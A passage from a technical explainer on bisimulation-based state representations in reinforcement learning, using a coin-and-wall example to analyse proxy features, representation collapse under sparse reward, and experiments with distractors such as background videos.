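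For example, suppose a coin is one step to the left in one state and one step to the right in another, and the policy always steps towards it. Both states earn 10 and lead to End, so they are at distance zero. If an encoder merged them, the policy couldn't tell which way to step. DBC's critic discourages this merger because "step left" has a different value in each state, but it does so only if the data include steps in the wrong direction.

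The four-state example has a similar problem. Suppose the agent takes only when there is a wall. The expected reward is then i·p, which is 1 in (1,1) and 0 in the other three states. On-policy bisimulation merges (1,0) with (0,0) and (0,1), the two states that have no coin. The encoder no longer distinguishes the state with the missed coin from the states without one, so the policy can't learn to take that coin, and the agent keeps producing the data that led to the merger.

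The representation keeps the wall because the policy uses it. Luo and colleagues prove that the on-policy metric ignores irrelevant noise if the policy ignores it too. This policy depends on the wall, so (1,1) and (1,0) are at distance 1, even though taking would earn the same reward in both.

With a penalty of 0.5 for taking, the mistake lowers the agent's reward, but (1,0) and (0,0) stay merged. Leaving earns 0 in both states, so their distance is still zero, even though the agent should take in the first and leave in the second.

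Zhang, McAllister and colleagues prove that if the policy keeps improving until it is optimal, the metric converges to the one for the optimal policy. In the example with the charge, that metric keeps the coin and drops the wall, as the designers would want. But the theorem assumes that the policy keeps improving, and a merged encoder may prevent that.

*Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* proves that if policy improvement has error δ_GI and policy evaluation has error δ_PE, the policy's eventual shortfall is at most (δ_GI + 2γδ_PE)/(1 − γ)². When (1,0) and (0,0) are merged, any single action loses 0.5 in one of them. With an improvement error of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the bound is at least 50, far more than the agent can earn in this example, so the theorem does not rule out an agent that never learns to take the coin.

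### When exploration breaks the loop

Now suppose the agent does the opposite of what its policy recommends 5% of the time.

| State | Chance of taking | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1): coin and wall | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| (1,0): coin, no wall | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| (0,1): wall, no coin | 0.95 | 0 |
| (0,0): neither | 0.05 | 0 |

The distance between (1,0) and (0,0) is now 0.05, while the distance between (1,1) and (0,1) is 0.95. Both pairs differ only in whether there is a coin. Exploration has separated the missed coin from the empty state only slightly.

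Because the loss squares each error, the incentive to keep (1,0) and (0,0) apart is even weaker. With ε = 0.01, (1,0) makes up 0.5% of the states. If the agent always took, merging them would add about 2 × 0.005 = 0.01 to the loss. With 5% exploration, the errors shrink from 1 to 0.05, so merging them adds about 0.000025, which is 400 times less.

Losses that depend on the action keep more of the signal. If RevBis gives the reward difference its full weight, a sampled "take" in (1,0) differs by 1 from a sampled "take" in (0,0), however rare such samples are. Merging the two states then adds about 0.0005 to the loss, only 20 times less than if the agent always took. The critic's error also falls in proportion to the exploration rate, not its square. Both can therefore help recover the coin, but neither provides any information about it if the agent never takes in (1,0).

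DBC explores partly through soft actor-critic, which pushes the policy towards choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/temperature). With the charge of 0.5 and an encoder that reads only the wall, taking when there is no wall is worth 0.01 − 0.5 = −0.49 on average, and leaving is worth 0. At DBC's starting temperature of 0.1, the agent would take about 0.7% of the time when there is no wall. The temperature changes during training, so this rate may rise or fall.

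The replay buffer also preserves earlier exploration, so the actions DBC compares may come from much older policies. Suppose 10% of the relevant steps without a wall come from an early period when the agent took half the time, and it never took on such steps afterwards. The buffer would still show the agent taking on 5% of them, until new steps replace the old ones.

Exploration breaks the loop if the encoder separates (1,0) from (0,0) before the evidence becomes too rare. The policy can then learn to choose "take" in (1,0), which raises the distance between the two states from 0.05 to 0.95 and makes the coin much easier for the encoder to keep. A brief period of exploration might be enough, provided the network can recognise the coin and the update is strong enough to use the evidence.

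Instead of taking at random, an agent can explore using a bonus for unusual states, but a bonus based on the same metric may miss the coin. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* measures how unusual a state is by comparing its predicted reward and next encoding with the average for a batch. The method makes these predictions from the current encoding. If (1,0) and (0,0) have the same encoding, their predictions are the same for any given action, so the bonus gives the agent no extra reason to investigate the missed coin. A bonus based on the raw image could distinguish the two states, though it might also lead the agent to investigate clouds.

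### What the actor and the critic encode

The encoder's features also depend on whether the actor, the critic or both train it. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared agents whose actor and critic share an encoder with agents whose actor and critic each have their own. They used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels, and measured how much information each encoder's output contained about four things. The table shows how much more or less information the separate encoders contained than the shared one, for agents trained with Proximal Policy Optimization.

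| Information in the encoder's output | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action links two successive observations | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are successive | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues explain the difference with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor only needs features that show whether the current part is defective, but the critic must predict the agent's return, which depends on how many parts are left. An actor given only the critic's ideal features could do no better than reject every part.

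This matters for DBC because its encoder receives the critic's gradient but not the actor's. However, DBC's critic estimates a value for each action, while the critic in this study estimates one value for each state. Training DBC's critic is therefore more likely to preserve information about actions. The study also did not test soft actor-critic, which DBC uses.

Adding the MICo loss to the actor's encoder usually increased its information about values, levels and successive observations, and reduced its information about actions. It also generally lowered performance. Training the actor's encoder to predict the dynamics generally had the opposite effect on all four types of information. Data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, changed them little but improved scores with all three algorithms in the study.

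None of these measures shows whether an encoder uses the coin or the wall. A critic could even predict values without using either, if it recognises the level and has memorised where it ends.

The critic also affected the actor when they shared no encoder. In most cases, adding MICo to the critic alone led the agent to collect observations that contained more information about value. With Proximal Policy Optimization, the actor's encoder did not extract a noticeably larger fraction of that information, so Garcin and colleagues attribute the effect to the data. The critic's estimates guide the policy's updates, and the policy determines which observations the agent collects next. A critic that assigns high value to walls could likewise lead an agent towards walls and away from coins elsewhere. If this reduced the share of separating states from 1% to 0.1%, the loss for reading only the wall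 would fall from 0.0198 to 0.002.

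## How sparse reward erases features the goal needs

An encoder can discard information about coins before the agent has ever collected one. Early in training, an agent may take thousands of steps without earning any reward. If the encoder separates states only by reward, nothing trains it to distinguish a corridor with a coin from an empty one, and it may map both to the same point. This collapse is most likely when rewards are sparse, meaning that nearly every step earns zero.

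### How the policy limits the distances

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that no two states can be further apart under the on-policy metric than

c_R/(1 − c_T) × (the largest difference in expected reward between two states under π),

where c_R and c_T are the weights of the reward and transition terms. The argument is the one behind the earlier limit on D, but it uses the rewards that the current policy earns instead of the highest and lowest rewards available. An agent that always steps left in the corridor earns 0 in every cell, so every on-policy distance is 0. The ordinary metric still puts cells 2 and 3 at distance 19, because it also compares what a step right would earn.

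They also derive an exact formula for the average distance. Suppose transitions are deterministic, and we draw two states independently from those the policy visits in the long run. One step later, the two states are again a random pair of the same kind. The average distance M therefore satisfies M = c_R × (average reward difference) + c_T × M, which gives

M = c_R/(1 − c_T) × (average reward difference).

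For example, an agent walks round a circular track of 100 cells, one of which gives a reward of 1. Two random cells differ in reward with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198. With c_R = 1 and c_T = 0.99, the average distance is 0.0198 / (1 − 0.99) = 1.98. On a track of 10,000 cells with one rewarding cell, the average distance is only 0.02, so an encoder that maps the whole track to one point has a very small average error. If the policy turns back before the rewarding cell, the average distance is zero, however large the reward.

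### Embedding explosion

The opposite failure is embedding explosion, in which the encodings keep moving apart. DBC computes its target distances from the dynamics model's predictions. Suppose the predicted next encodings are always 5% further apart than the current ones. With γ = 0.99, each round of training multiplies distances by about 1.05 × 0.99 = 1.04, so they double in about 18 rounds.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prevent this with a norm constraint that shortens any encoding or prediction longer than c_R(Rmax − Rmin)/(2(1 − c_T)). For rewards between 0 and 1 and the weights above, the maximum length is 50, so no two encodings can be more than 100 apart, which is the theoretical limit. The constraint does not prevent collapse, because an encoder that maps every state to one point satisfies it.

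They also found that setting both weights to 0.5 made DBC much more stable on a sparse task, even without the constraint. But a reward difference ten steps away is then multiplied by 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, compared with 0.90 for c_T = 0.99, so a distant coin barely affects the metric. Their guarantee about values also becomes useless if the agent's discount factor is still 0.99, because it allows an extra difference of 196 between two values that can differ by at most 100. They speculate that the critic, which still uses the longer horizon, may preserve the missing information.

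### Intrinsic reward and inverse dynamics

The researchers add two training signals to counter collapse. The first is an intrinsic reward, a bonus that grows with the dynamics model's error in predicting the next encoding. They add it to the task reward, so it affects both the policy and the metric. The metric can then separate states with equal task rewards, and the agent has a reason to visit unfamiliar places.

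The bonus separates states by how hard they are to predict, which may have nothing to do with coins. It should also fade as the predictions improve, and distinctions that depend on it can fade too. The agent needs the bonus most when the encoder has already collapsed, but then every next encoding is the same and easy to predict, so the bonus disappears.

The second signal doesn't depend on reward. An inverse-dynamics model must predict the agent's action from the encodings before and after it, which is impossible if all encodings are the same. This loss preserves information about what the agent can control, which may not include the intended feature. An agent that pushes against a wall stays where it is, so predicting the direction of the push may require encoding which side the wall is on. A coin at the far end of the corridor doesn't help predict the action until the agent reaches it.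 The loss could therefore preserve information about the wall but not the coin.

*Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023) hides blocks of the input images and adds a reconstruction loss on the representations, to keep information that the reward does not reflect.

### Experiments with sparse rewards

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong tested these repairs on several simulated tasks. In Cartpole, the agent normally earns reward while the pole is within 12 degrees of upright, which they reduced to 0.12 degrees. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to build up momentum to climb a hill, and only reaching the top earns a large reward. In both tasks, they added random numbers to the state as distractors, up to three times as many as the real variables. They also used two tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of robot simulations, in which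 the agent learned from images with or without natural videos in the background.

| Task | DBC | Soft actor-critic, no bisimulation | With the repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Cartpole, no distractors | struggled | solved it | the norm constraint alone matched soft actor-critic |
| Sparse Cartpole, many distractors | struggled | failed | the norm constraint with intrinsic reward solved it |
| Mountain Car | failed | failed | needed both the norm constraint and intrinsic reward; inverse dynamics made learning faster and steadier |
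| Running robot, background video | well behind | learned more slowly | learned fastest |
| Sparse Cartpole swing-up, background video | made no progress | started learning later | learned earliest |

In sparse Cartpole, DBC's encodings exploded, and the norm constraint kept them stable. With c_T = 0.5, the ratio of the average distance to the average reward difference matched the formula's prediction by the end of training. The evidence that collapse caused failures is less direct. In Mountain Car, soft actor-critic failed even without a bisimulation loss, so the intrinsic reward may have helped mainly by leading the agent to the top of the hill. In a sparse Pendulum task, the repaired method did about as well as DBC, and both did better than soft actor-critic when there were ten times as many distractors as real variables.

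The added numbers and videos were unrelated to the reward, so these results don't show whether the repaired encoders would choose a coin or a wall. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that removing information that seems unrelated to the task could lead to unsafe decisions in unseen scenarios. For example, a warehouse robot that never met a person in training earned no reward that depended on recognising one. If its encoder has dropped the details needed to recognise people, its policy cannot use those details later.

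### Predicting the missing reward

*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* tries to prevent collapse by replacing the observed reward difference with a predicted one. A network takes an encoding and an action and predicts a Gaussian distribution for the total discounted reward over the next few steps. The metric uses the average absolute difference between random samples from two of these distributions.

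The paper's collapse theorem concerns regions where the true reward is always zero but the samples still differ because they are random. If their standard deviation is σ, two independent samples differ by 2σ/√π on average, or about 1.13σ. The paper concludes that the average distance in such a region is positive and at most 1.13σ × c_R/(1 − c_T).

This randomness carries no information about the goal. Suppose the predicted mean is 0 and σ is the same everywhere. Every pair of states then has the same reward difference, so the metric's equation gives them all the same distance. A corridor with a coin is as far from an empty corridor as from the same corridor and coin under a different cloud. Even a state compared with itself gets this distance, which no encoder can reproduce. Training on these targets pushes all observations apart, which may preserve information about the coin until rewards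 arrive but also preserves information about the clouds.

The size of this effect can vary greatly. In the robot tasks, σ was kept between 0.0001 and 1, with c_R = 1 and c_T = 0.97, so the upper limit on the average distance is between 0.004 and 38.

The predicted mean can carry information about the goal once the agent has earned some reward. Because the prediction covers several steps, it can distinguish a state shortly before the coin from one where no coin is near. The paper also speculates that, after a few rewards, the predictor may forecast rewards for similar steps. If all those earlier rewards came from coins beside walls, the predictor might forecast a reward for a wall alone. The metric would then separate a wall with no coin from an empty cell until the agent tried the wall and earned nothing.

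In robot manipulation tasks with the exploration bonus switched off, predicted rewards worked better than observed ones on most of the three tasks. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from looking several steps ahead and how much from the noise. Adding equally large noise to the observed rewards would help separate the two. With the bonus, the full method succeeded 98.4% of the time on a pushing task, compared with 65.0% for RAP, an earlier bisimulation-based method. Neither result shows whether the encoder had kept a proxy.

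### Missing transitions in recorded data

An offline agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps and cannot go back to look for a coin. *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zang, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies why bisimulation often works poorly in this setting.

The training loss measures only how far d(s, t) is from the reward difference plus γd(s′, t′), where s′ and t′ are the next states. If the data cover everything the policy can reach, a loss of zero implies correct distances. Zang and colleagues prove that this implication fails when the data lack steps that start from the next states. In their example, the recorded steps from s and t both earn a reward of 0. An encoder can put s and t at any distance C and their next states at distance C/γ. The loss is then zero for every C, although the true distance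 between s and t is 0.

The same algebra allows an encoder to erase a real difference. In the earlier two-door example, the recordings stopped before the agent could take the coin behind door A. An encoder can therefore assign distance zero between the two doors, and between the two rooms behind them, and still have zero loss, although the true distance between the doors is 0.9.

Zang and colleagues use an expectile loss to reduce overfitting to incomplete data. The loss gives weight τ to errors where the target distance is larger than the encoder's, and weight 1 − τ to other errors. In the earlier exploration example, the agent took the coin in (1,0) only 5% of the time, so a reward sampled there differs from one sampled in (0,0) by 1 in 5% of comparisons and by 0 in the rest. The best-fitting distance is 0.05 with the ordinary setting τ = 0.5, 0.11 with τ = 0.7, and 0.84 with τ = 0.99.

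The loss therefore makes a rarely taken coin harder to erase. It doesn't remove the wall from the representation, because this agent usually takes the coin in (1,1) and leaves it in (1,0). The distance between those two states rises from 0.905 to 0.957 when τ increases from 0.5 to 0.7. If the recordings contain no reward from a coin without a wall, changing τ can't supply it.

Reward scaling causes a separate problem for SimSR, which measures the angle between encodings. Zang and colleagues take the largest distance it can represent to be 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a reward weight of 1, the target distances can reach 100. They therefore rescale rewards to between 0 and 1 and multiply the reward term by 1 − γ, which lowers the maximum target distance to 1. A weight below 1 − γ would also keep the distances within range, but it would loosen their bound on the value error.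 MICo's distance has no such limit, and they found that scaling could harm MICo.

They trained encoders on recorded data, froze them, and then trained policies on the encodings. On 12 datasets from simulated robots, SimSR almost always failed without reward scaling. With scaling, it performed about as well as the same offline algorithm without a bisimulation encoder, and the expectile loss improved it further. On eight image datasets, reward scaling and the expectile loss together raised SimSR's total score from 3,507 to 4,043, and the expectile loss raised MICo's from 2,715 to 3,253. The gains varied between datasets, and MICo's score fell slightly on one.

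### Whether the repairs keep the coin or the wall

Suppose an agent has seen coins and walls but has not yet earned any reward. The repairs differ in why the encoder would keep these features.

| Repair | What it helps to keep before any reward | When it favours the coin over the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Norm constraint | neither | never |
| Intrinsic reward | features that make the next encoding hard to predict | if coins are harder to predict than walls |
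| Inverse dynamics | features that help to identify the agent's action | if coins reveal more about its actions than walls do |
| Predicted reward | both, along with distractors | if the predictor associates reward with coins |
| Expectile loss | neither | if the data contain rewards that separate the two |
| Reward scaling | neither | never |

Exploration bonuses can also help indirectly, by leading the agent to a coin without a wall. In mazes without rewards, agents using the bonus from *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* covered 87% of one maze in 100,000 steps, compared with 71% for the best alternative. In a maze with bottlenecks they covered only 47%, compared with 46%. If the only coin without a wall were in the part of that maze the agent didn't reach, the agent would still have no reward that distinguished the coin from the wall.

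## What experiments with distractors show

Most experiments with bisimulation encoders test whether they ignore distractors, such as a video playing behind a simulated robot. If the video changes independently of the reward, the training data contain many pairs of observations with different backgrounds and equal rewards, and training on these pairs pushes the encoder to drop the background. The data contain no such pairs for a wall that always stands beside the coin. How much we can learn about proxies from an experiment therefore depends on whether its irrelevant feature was correlated with the reward in training.

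### Videos behind a robot

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC, which trains distances between encodings to match bisimulation distances, on nine robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with the robot in front of a plain background, drifting coloured circles or a natural video. They compared it with several agents, including SLAC, which learns by reconstructing images, and DeepMDP, which trains its encoder to predict rewards and its own next encoding. SLAC generally did best on plain backgrounds. With the circles, DBC maintained its performance while the other methods declined, and with the videos it substantially outperformed them.

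Zhang and colleagues also tested two kinds of transfer. An agent trained with the circles could still do its task when the background was video instead. An encoder trained for walking also worked for standing and running, which are closely related tasks. The researchers expect the same encoder to fail at picking up objects, because nothing in a reward for walking trains it to represent them.

Neither the circles nor the videos had any connection to the reward.

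A driving test in the CARLA simulator had more realistic distractors, such as clouds, shadows and the colours of other cars. The agent had 1,000 steps to drive as far as it could along a highway with 20 other vehicles. Its reward was its progress in metres, minus penalties for collisions and steering. The table gives averages over 100 episodes.

| | Soft actor-critic | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
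| Successes (100 m) | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Distance | 123 m | 107 m | 179 m |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |
| Average steering | 16.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |

With 100 episodes per method, the gap between 24% and 17% is only about 1.2 standard errors. The 72 m gap in distance is clearer, with a standard error of about 11 m for each method, although the training curves come from only three random seeds. DeepMDP had the mildest crashes.

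The design did not link the weather to the reward. If the road had always been clear in sunshine and jammed under overcast skies, the sky would have predicted the agent's progress, and an encoder could have used it in place of the traffic.

### How much the metric contributes

Later comparisons were less favourable to DBC. *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation* (2022) tested it on tasks with moving backgrounds and a moving camera. Adding DBC to an agent that already used data augmentation lowered the agent's score in three environments, although corrected versions of the metric gave the best results overall.

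Luo and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of five bisimulation-based methods: DBC, DBC with the norm constraint, MICo, RAP and SimSR. They also tested soft actor-critic and DeepMDP, which don't use a metric loss. The study covered 20 tasks where the agent receives state variables and 14 where it receives images. Combining these tasks with different kinds of noise gave 370 configurations.

| What the agent receives | Noise |
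|---|---|
| State variables | 2 to 128 extra random numbers, redrawn at every step |
| State variables | random numbers mixed with the real variables by a fixed linear map |
| Images | a still photograph as background, in grey or colour |
| Images | a natural video as background, in grey or colour |
| Images | random pixels as background, redrawn at every step |

In all of these settings, the noise changes independently of the task and doesn't affect the reward. The study's formal definition restricts how the noise changes over time, so it could include a wall that starts every episode beside the coin and stays there, but none of the noise types is linked to the task in this way.

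SimSR did best on most tasks with state variables, and RAP on most tasks with images. DBC was consistently the worst of the seven methods. Soft actor-critic and DeepMDP also did well, and grey videos were hardly more difficult for them than a clean background. Many earlier papers, including the one that introduced DBC, had relied on grey videos to demonstrate robustness. Random pixels were the hardest background. When the researchers tested agents on backgrounds from outside the training set, every method struggled with still photographs, which offer less variety in training than videos do.

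To find out what made the better methods work, Luo and colleagues varied individual design choices on six of the state-variable tasks. One was layer normalization, which rescales each encoding so that its features have a standard average and spread. The table shows the average of the six scores, each out of 1,000.

| Method | Without layer normalization | With layer normalization |
|---|---|---|
| SimSR | 776 | 772 |
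| DBC with norm constraint | 520 | 570 |
| Soft actor-critic | 435 | 546 |
| MICo | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | 399 | 491 |
| DeepMDP | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | 226 | 312 |

SimSR gained nothing from the added normalization because it already normalizes its encodings in another way. DeepMDP more than doubled its score and caught up with SimSR without using any metric. SimSR also depended heavily on its self-prediction loss, which trains the encoder so that a model can predict the next encoding from the current one. Much of SimSR's advantage over the other bisimulation methods therefore came from parts that don't involve comparing rewards.

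The researchers then isolated the metric. They trained a second encoder with the metric loss alone, while a soft actor-critic agent that didn't use this encoder collected the data. This kept the agent's other losses from shaping the encoder, and it removed differences in the data due to each method's own policy. They measured the result with a denoising factor,

(N − P)/(N + P),

where P is the average distance between the encodings of two observations with the same task state but different noise, and N is the average distance between the encodings of two random observations. A perfect encoder scores 1. An encoder with P = 0.2 and N = 1 scores 0.67, and one that responds to a change of noise as strongly as to a change of everything scores 0.

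The metric loss alone removed some noise, but less than the self-prediction loss. Adding the metric loss to self-prediction generally did not improve results further. Layer normalization raised the denoising factor substantially with self-prediction but only modestly with the metric loss. Luo and colleagues call the metric's separate contribution marginal, at least for simulated robots controlled by soft actor-critic.

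This gives us less reason to expect these methods to protect against proxies. Self-prediction doesn't use the reward. It can remove random numbers that change at every step because an encoding that contains them is impossible to predict. But a fixed wall doesn't make the next encoding harder to predict, so this loss doesn't penalize the encoder for keeping it.

### Noise that persists

DBC has a related difficulty with distractors that persist from one step to the next. Bastankhah and colleagues trained it in a two-dimensional maze and added five random numbers to the agent's position. When they drew new numbers at every step, the encodings varied much less with the noise than with the position. When each number depended on its previous value, the encodings varied considerably more with the noise, even though the reward still didn't depend on it. They attribute this to DBC's dynamics model,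 which can predict the future noise from the present noise.

The loss function may explain why this matters. Suppose two states have equal rewards and differ only in noise, and their encodings are a distance n apart. If a share ρ of the noise difference remains at the next step, and the dynamics model predicts this correctly, the target distance is γρn. The target is 0 for noise that is new at every step (ρ = 0). If the noise never changes (ρ = 1), the target is 0.99n with DBC's discount factor of 0.99, and the distance takes about 69 rounds of updating to halve.

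A wall stays in place for the whole episode, so it is more like the second kind of noise. DBC may therefore be slow to drop it even when the data contain separating states that prove it irrelevant.

Bastankhah and colleagues also changed the reward. The first reward depended on the agent's distance from a fixed goal, and therefore on both of the agent's coordinates. The encodings became much less sensitive to the vertical coordinate under a second reward that depended only on the horizontal one. This fits the exact theory, in which the representation follows the reward even if the designer has rewarded the wrong feature.

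### Learned encodings against exact distances

With images, nobody can calculate the true bisimulation distances, so researchers have to judge an encoder indirectly. *Using Bisimulation Metrics to Analyze and Evaluate Latent State Representations* (Albers, Suau de Castro and Oliehoek, 2021) uses a world small enough to calculate them exactly. An agent moves around a grid of nine cells and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the centre. Each observation contains the agent's position, its orientation and an irrelevant feature drawn at random from five values, independently of everything else. Every true state therefore has five bisimilar versions, and the feature has no correlation with the reward.

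The agent was a Deep Q-Network, a standard neural network that estimates the value of each action. The researchers calculated the correlation between distances in the network's hidden layer and exact bisimulation distances over all pairs of states. A correlation of 1 would mean the network had learned the ideal representation.

No network reached 1. In a typical run, training went through three overlapping phases:

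1. The hidden layer grouped states by their immediate rewards, and then by their rewards over several steps.
2. Its distances became more similar to the bisimulation distances.
3. It increasingly grouped states by their action values, and the similarity to bisimulation fell again.

The outcome also depended on the size of the network and the numerical range of the irrelevant feature. Larger networks did not get as close to the ideal representation during training, because they had enough capacity to learn the right values without grouping bisimilar states together. Giving the irrelevant feature values from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 1 put bisimilar states further apart in the input, which made them harder to merge.

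Albers and colleagues then added a loss that pulled the hidden layer towards the exact distances. In one small network, this raised the final correlation from 0.11 to 0.98. Networks trained with the extra loss generally chose optimal actions more often than ordinary networks when the irrelevant feature took moderately unfamiliar values, but they did worse when the values came from a range hundreds of times wider than in training.

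The researchers attribute this reversal to the distances between states in the ideal representation. Two states with different optimal actions are on average 0.144 apart, and two with the same optimal action are 0.141 apart. In a representation based on action values, the averages are 0.333 and 0.175. The trained networks still responded slightly to the irrelevant feature, and an extreme value could push an encoding far enough to change the action. This takes a smaller push when states with different optimal actions are close together.

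The extra loss needs a complete list of states and their exact distances. In the four-state coin example, anyone who could supply that list would already have included the coin without a wall.

### A method that replaces the distance with prediction

A more recent method drops the metric altogether. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, aim for the bisimulation relation itself. Their method, VIBES, modifies Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined experience. Dreamer's encoder has to help reconstruct the image. VIBES replaces this requirement with two others:

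- **Reward:** the encoding must predict the reward for the chosen action.
- **Dynamics:** the encoding must predict the next encoding as well as the full history of observations does.

To enforce the second requirement, VIBES trains two predictors of the next encoding. One receives only the current encoding and the action. The other, called the adversary, also receives the earlier observations. If the encoder has dropped information needed for the prediction, the adversary predicts more accurately, and training reduces the gap between the two.

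Freed and colleagues prove that if an encoder can meet both requirements exactly, and the data cover all histories and actions, the best solutions group histories by a bisimulation relation. An encoder that keeps everything meets the requirements too. The pressure to discard distractors comes from a limit on the encoding's capacity, which the theorem doesn't cover. The noise that creates this limit also prevents the encoder from meeting the requirements exactly. The condition on the data excludes the case where the agent never sees a coin without a wall.

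The VIBES experiments used the Distracting Control Suite, which adds background videos, camera movements and changes in the robot's colour to six robot tasks. The agents had not seen the test videos before. The table shows returns after 500,000 steps, averaged over five random seeds.

| Method | All six tasks | Reacher |
|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 930 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 925 |
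| HRSSM, another bisimulation-based method | 599 | 598 |
| VIBES with image reconstruction instead | 417 | 360 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 332 |
| DBC | 68 | 89 |

In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target whose position changes between episodes. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods neglect the target because the agent's actions don't move it, whereas VIBES has to keep it to predict the reward. The agent doesn't control a coin either, so this is encouraging for intended features. But the target's position varied independently of the background. If the target had always been next to a coloured post, the post would have predicted the reward just as well.

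To check directly what the encoder keeps, the researchers used two robot-arm tasks, lifting a cube and turning a tap. Each episode took place in front of one of 88 indoor scenes, chosen at random. For each image, they found the five images from other episodes with the most similar encodings and calculated what share showed the same scene. An encoder with no information about the background would score about 1.1%.

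| | VIBES | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Same scene, cube task | 8.0% | 40.9% |
| Same scene, tap task | 5.6% | 41.0% |
| Return, cube task | 562 | 607 |
| Return, tap task | 757 | 851 |

VIBES had removed most but not all of the background, since 8.0% is about seven times chance. The two methods' returns did not differ statistically significantly, although VIBES used less than a third as many parameters. An agent can evidently perform well while its encoder sorts images largely by background, so returns alone are a poor guide to what an encoder has kept.

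Freed and colleagues acknowledge that VIBES discards whatever has no influence on its single reward, and that a new reward requires a new representation.

### Why these results don't extend to proxies

The four-state example shows how the two problems differ for an encoder. Suppose a cloud appears in half the states, independently of the coin and the wall. An encoder that represents both the coin and the cloud places states that differ only in the cloud at distance 1 instead of the correct 0. Half of all pairs differ in the cloud, so the average error under DBC's squared loss is 0.5. Dropping the cloud removes all of this error.

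By the earlier calculation, switching from the wall to the coin lowers the loss by 0.0198 if the two disagree in 1% of states, while dropping the cloud lowers it by about 25 times as much. If the wall and the coin never disagree, switching doesn't lower the loss at all. An encoder can therefore succeed on every background in these studies and still represent the wall instead of the coin.

An encoder that reads only the wall could even get a perfect denoising factor. If the testers change the video but leave the coin and the wall alone, the encoding doesn't change, so P is 0 and the factor is 1. The testers could detect the proxy with the same measure if they also redrew the wall independently of the coin. With each feature present half the time, P and N would both be 0.5 and the factor would be 0, while an encoder that reads the coin would still score 1. But the testers would have to decide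 in advance that the wall counts as noise, which is less obvious than it is for a video of passing traffic.

A brief search turned up no published test of a bisimulation encoder on a goal misgeneralization task. One could train DBC on CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level, then move the coin and record where the agent goes. The test would also need to check whether the encoding changes when the coin is removed, because an agent may run past a coin that its encoder still represents. The closest existing experiment is about training in several environments and uses a version of Cartpole with a feature correlated with the reward.

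## Using several training environments to separate the features

If the coin is always beside the wall, training on more levels of the same kind doesn't help an agent learn which of the two the reward depends on. Adding levels that arrange coins and walls differently can help it distinguish them. Some methods compare environments that the designers supply, and others search for levels where an agent that follows a proxy does badly.

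### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced invariant causal prediction in 2016 to find the causes of a target variable from data collected under different conditions. If the coin causes the reward, the rule that links them should stay the same wherever the walls are. A rule that predicts the reward from the walls holds only while they stay near the coins.

The method tries every subset of the candidate variables and tests whether the same rule predicts the target from that subset in every environment. It returns only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. At the chosen confidence level, all the variables it returns are true causes, but it may miss others.

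Suppose two environments each contain two of the four states in the example, and the agent always chooses "take". In environment A, the coin and the wall always occur together, and half the episodes have a coin. In environment B, they never occur together, and a fifth of the episodes have a coin. The reward for "take" is i in both environments.

| Features used | Chance of reward in A | Chance of reward in B | Same rule? |
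|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.2 | no |
| Wall | 1 with a wall, 0 without | 0 with a wall, 1 without | no |
| Coin | 1 with a coin, 0 without | 1 with a coin, 0 without | yes |
| Coin and wall | 1 with a coin, 0 without | 1 with a coin, 0 without | yes |

Only the coin appears in both passing subsets, so the method returns it. Neither environment alone would have been enough to single out the coin, because the wall predicts the reward perfectly in each.

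If "take" gives a reward of p instead, the rows for the coin and the wall swap their results, and the method returns the wall. It has correctly found the cause of the reward, but the designers wanted the coin.

If the coin and the wall always occur together in B as well, the wall alone and the coin alone both pass. No feature appears in both subsets, so the method returns nothing. Adding a hundred more environments with different skies but the same link between coin and wall would not change this. An encoder trained on the same data would instead keep one of the two features, without indicating that the choice was arbitrary.

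The method can also return no variables when the data are enough to tell the features apart. If half the episodes in B had a coin, as in A, the overall chance of reward would be 0.5 in both environments. The empty subset would then pass, and because it contains no variables, the method would return none. Exact bisimulation would still drop the wall, because A and B together contain all four states.

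### One task behind different observations

In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to reinforcement learning. In a block MDP, the agent sees the hidden state only through observations, and each observation can come from only one hidden state. The training environments share hidden states, dynamics and reward, but differ in how hidden states produce observations. For a dishwashing robot, the hidden state could be the position and dirtiness of each dish, while the observations also include wallpaper that differs from kitchen to kitchen.

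For the coin example, the hidden state would be whether there is a coin, and each environment would have its own rule for placing walls. In the basic setting, the irrelevant details are redrawn at every step. Zhang and colleagues also allow a relaxed version in which these details persist, depend on the hidden state and behave differently in each environment, as long as they don't affect the expected reward. This version covers a wall that stays beside the coin for a whole episode.

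Bisimulation can be extended to several environments by treating them as one large decision process that contains all their states. Observations from different environments can then belong to the same group. By the earlier theorem, keeping the causal ancestors of reward satisfies the two conditions in all the environments, so the remaining problem is to find those variables.

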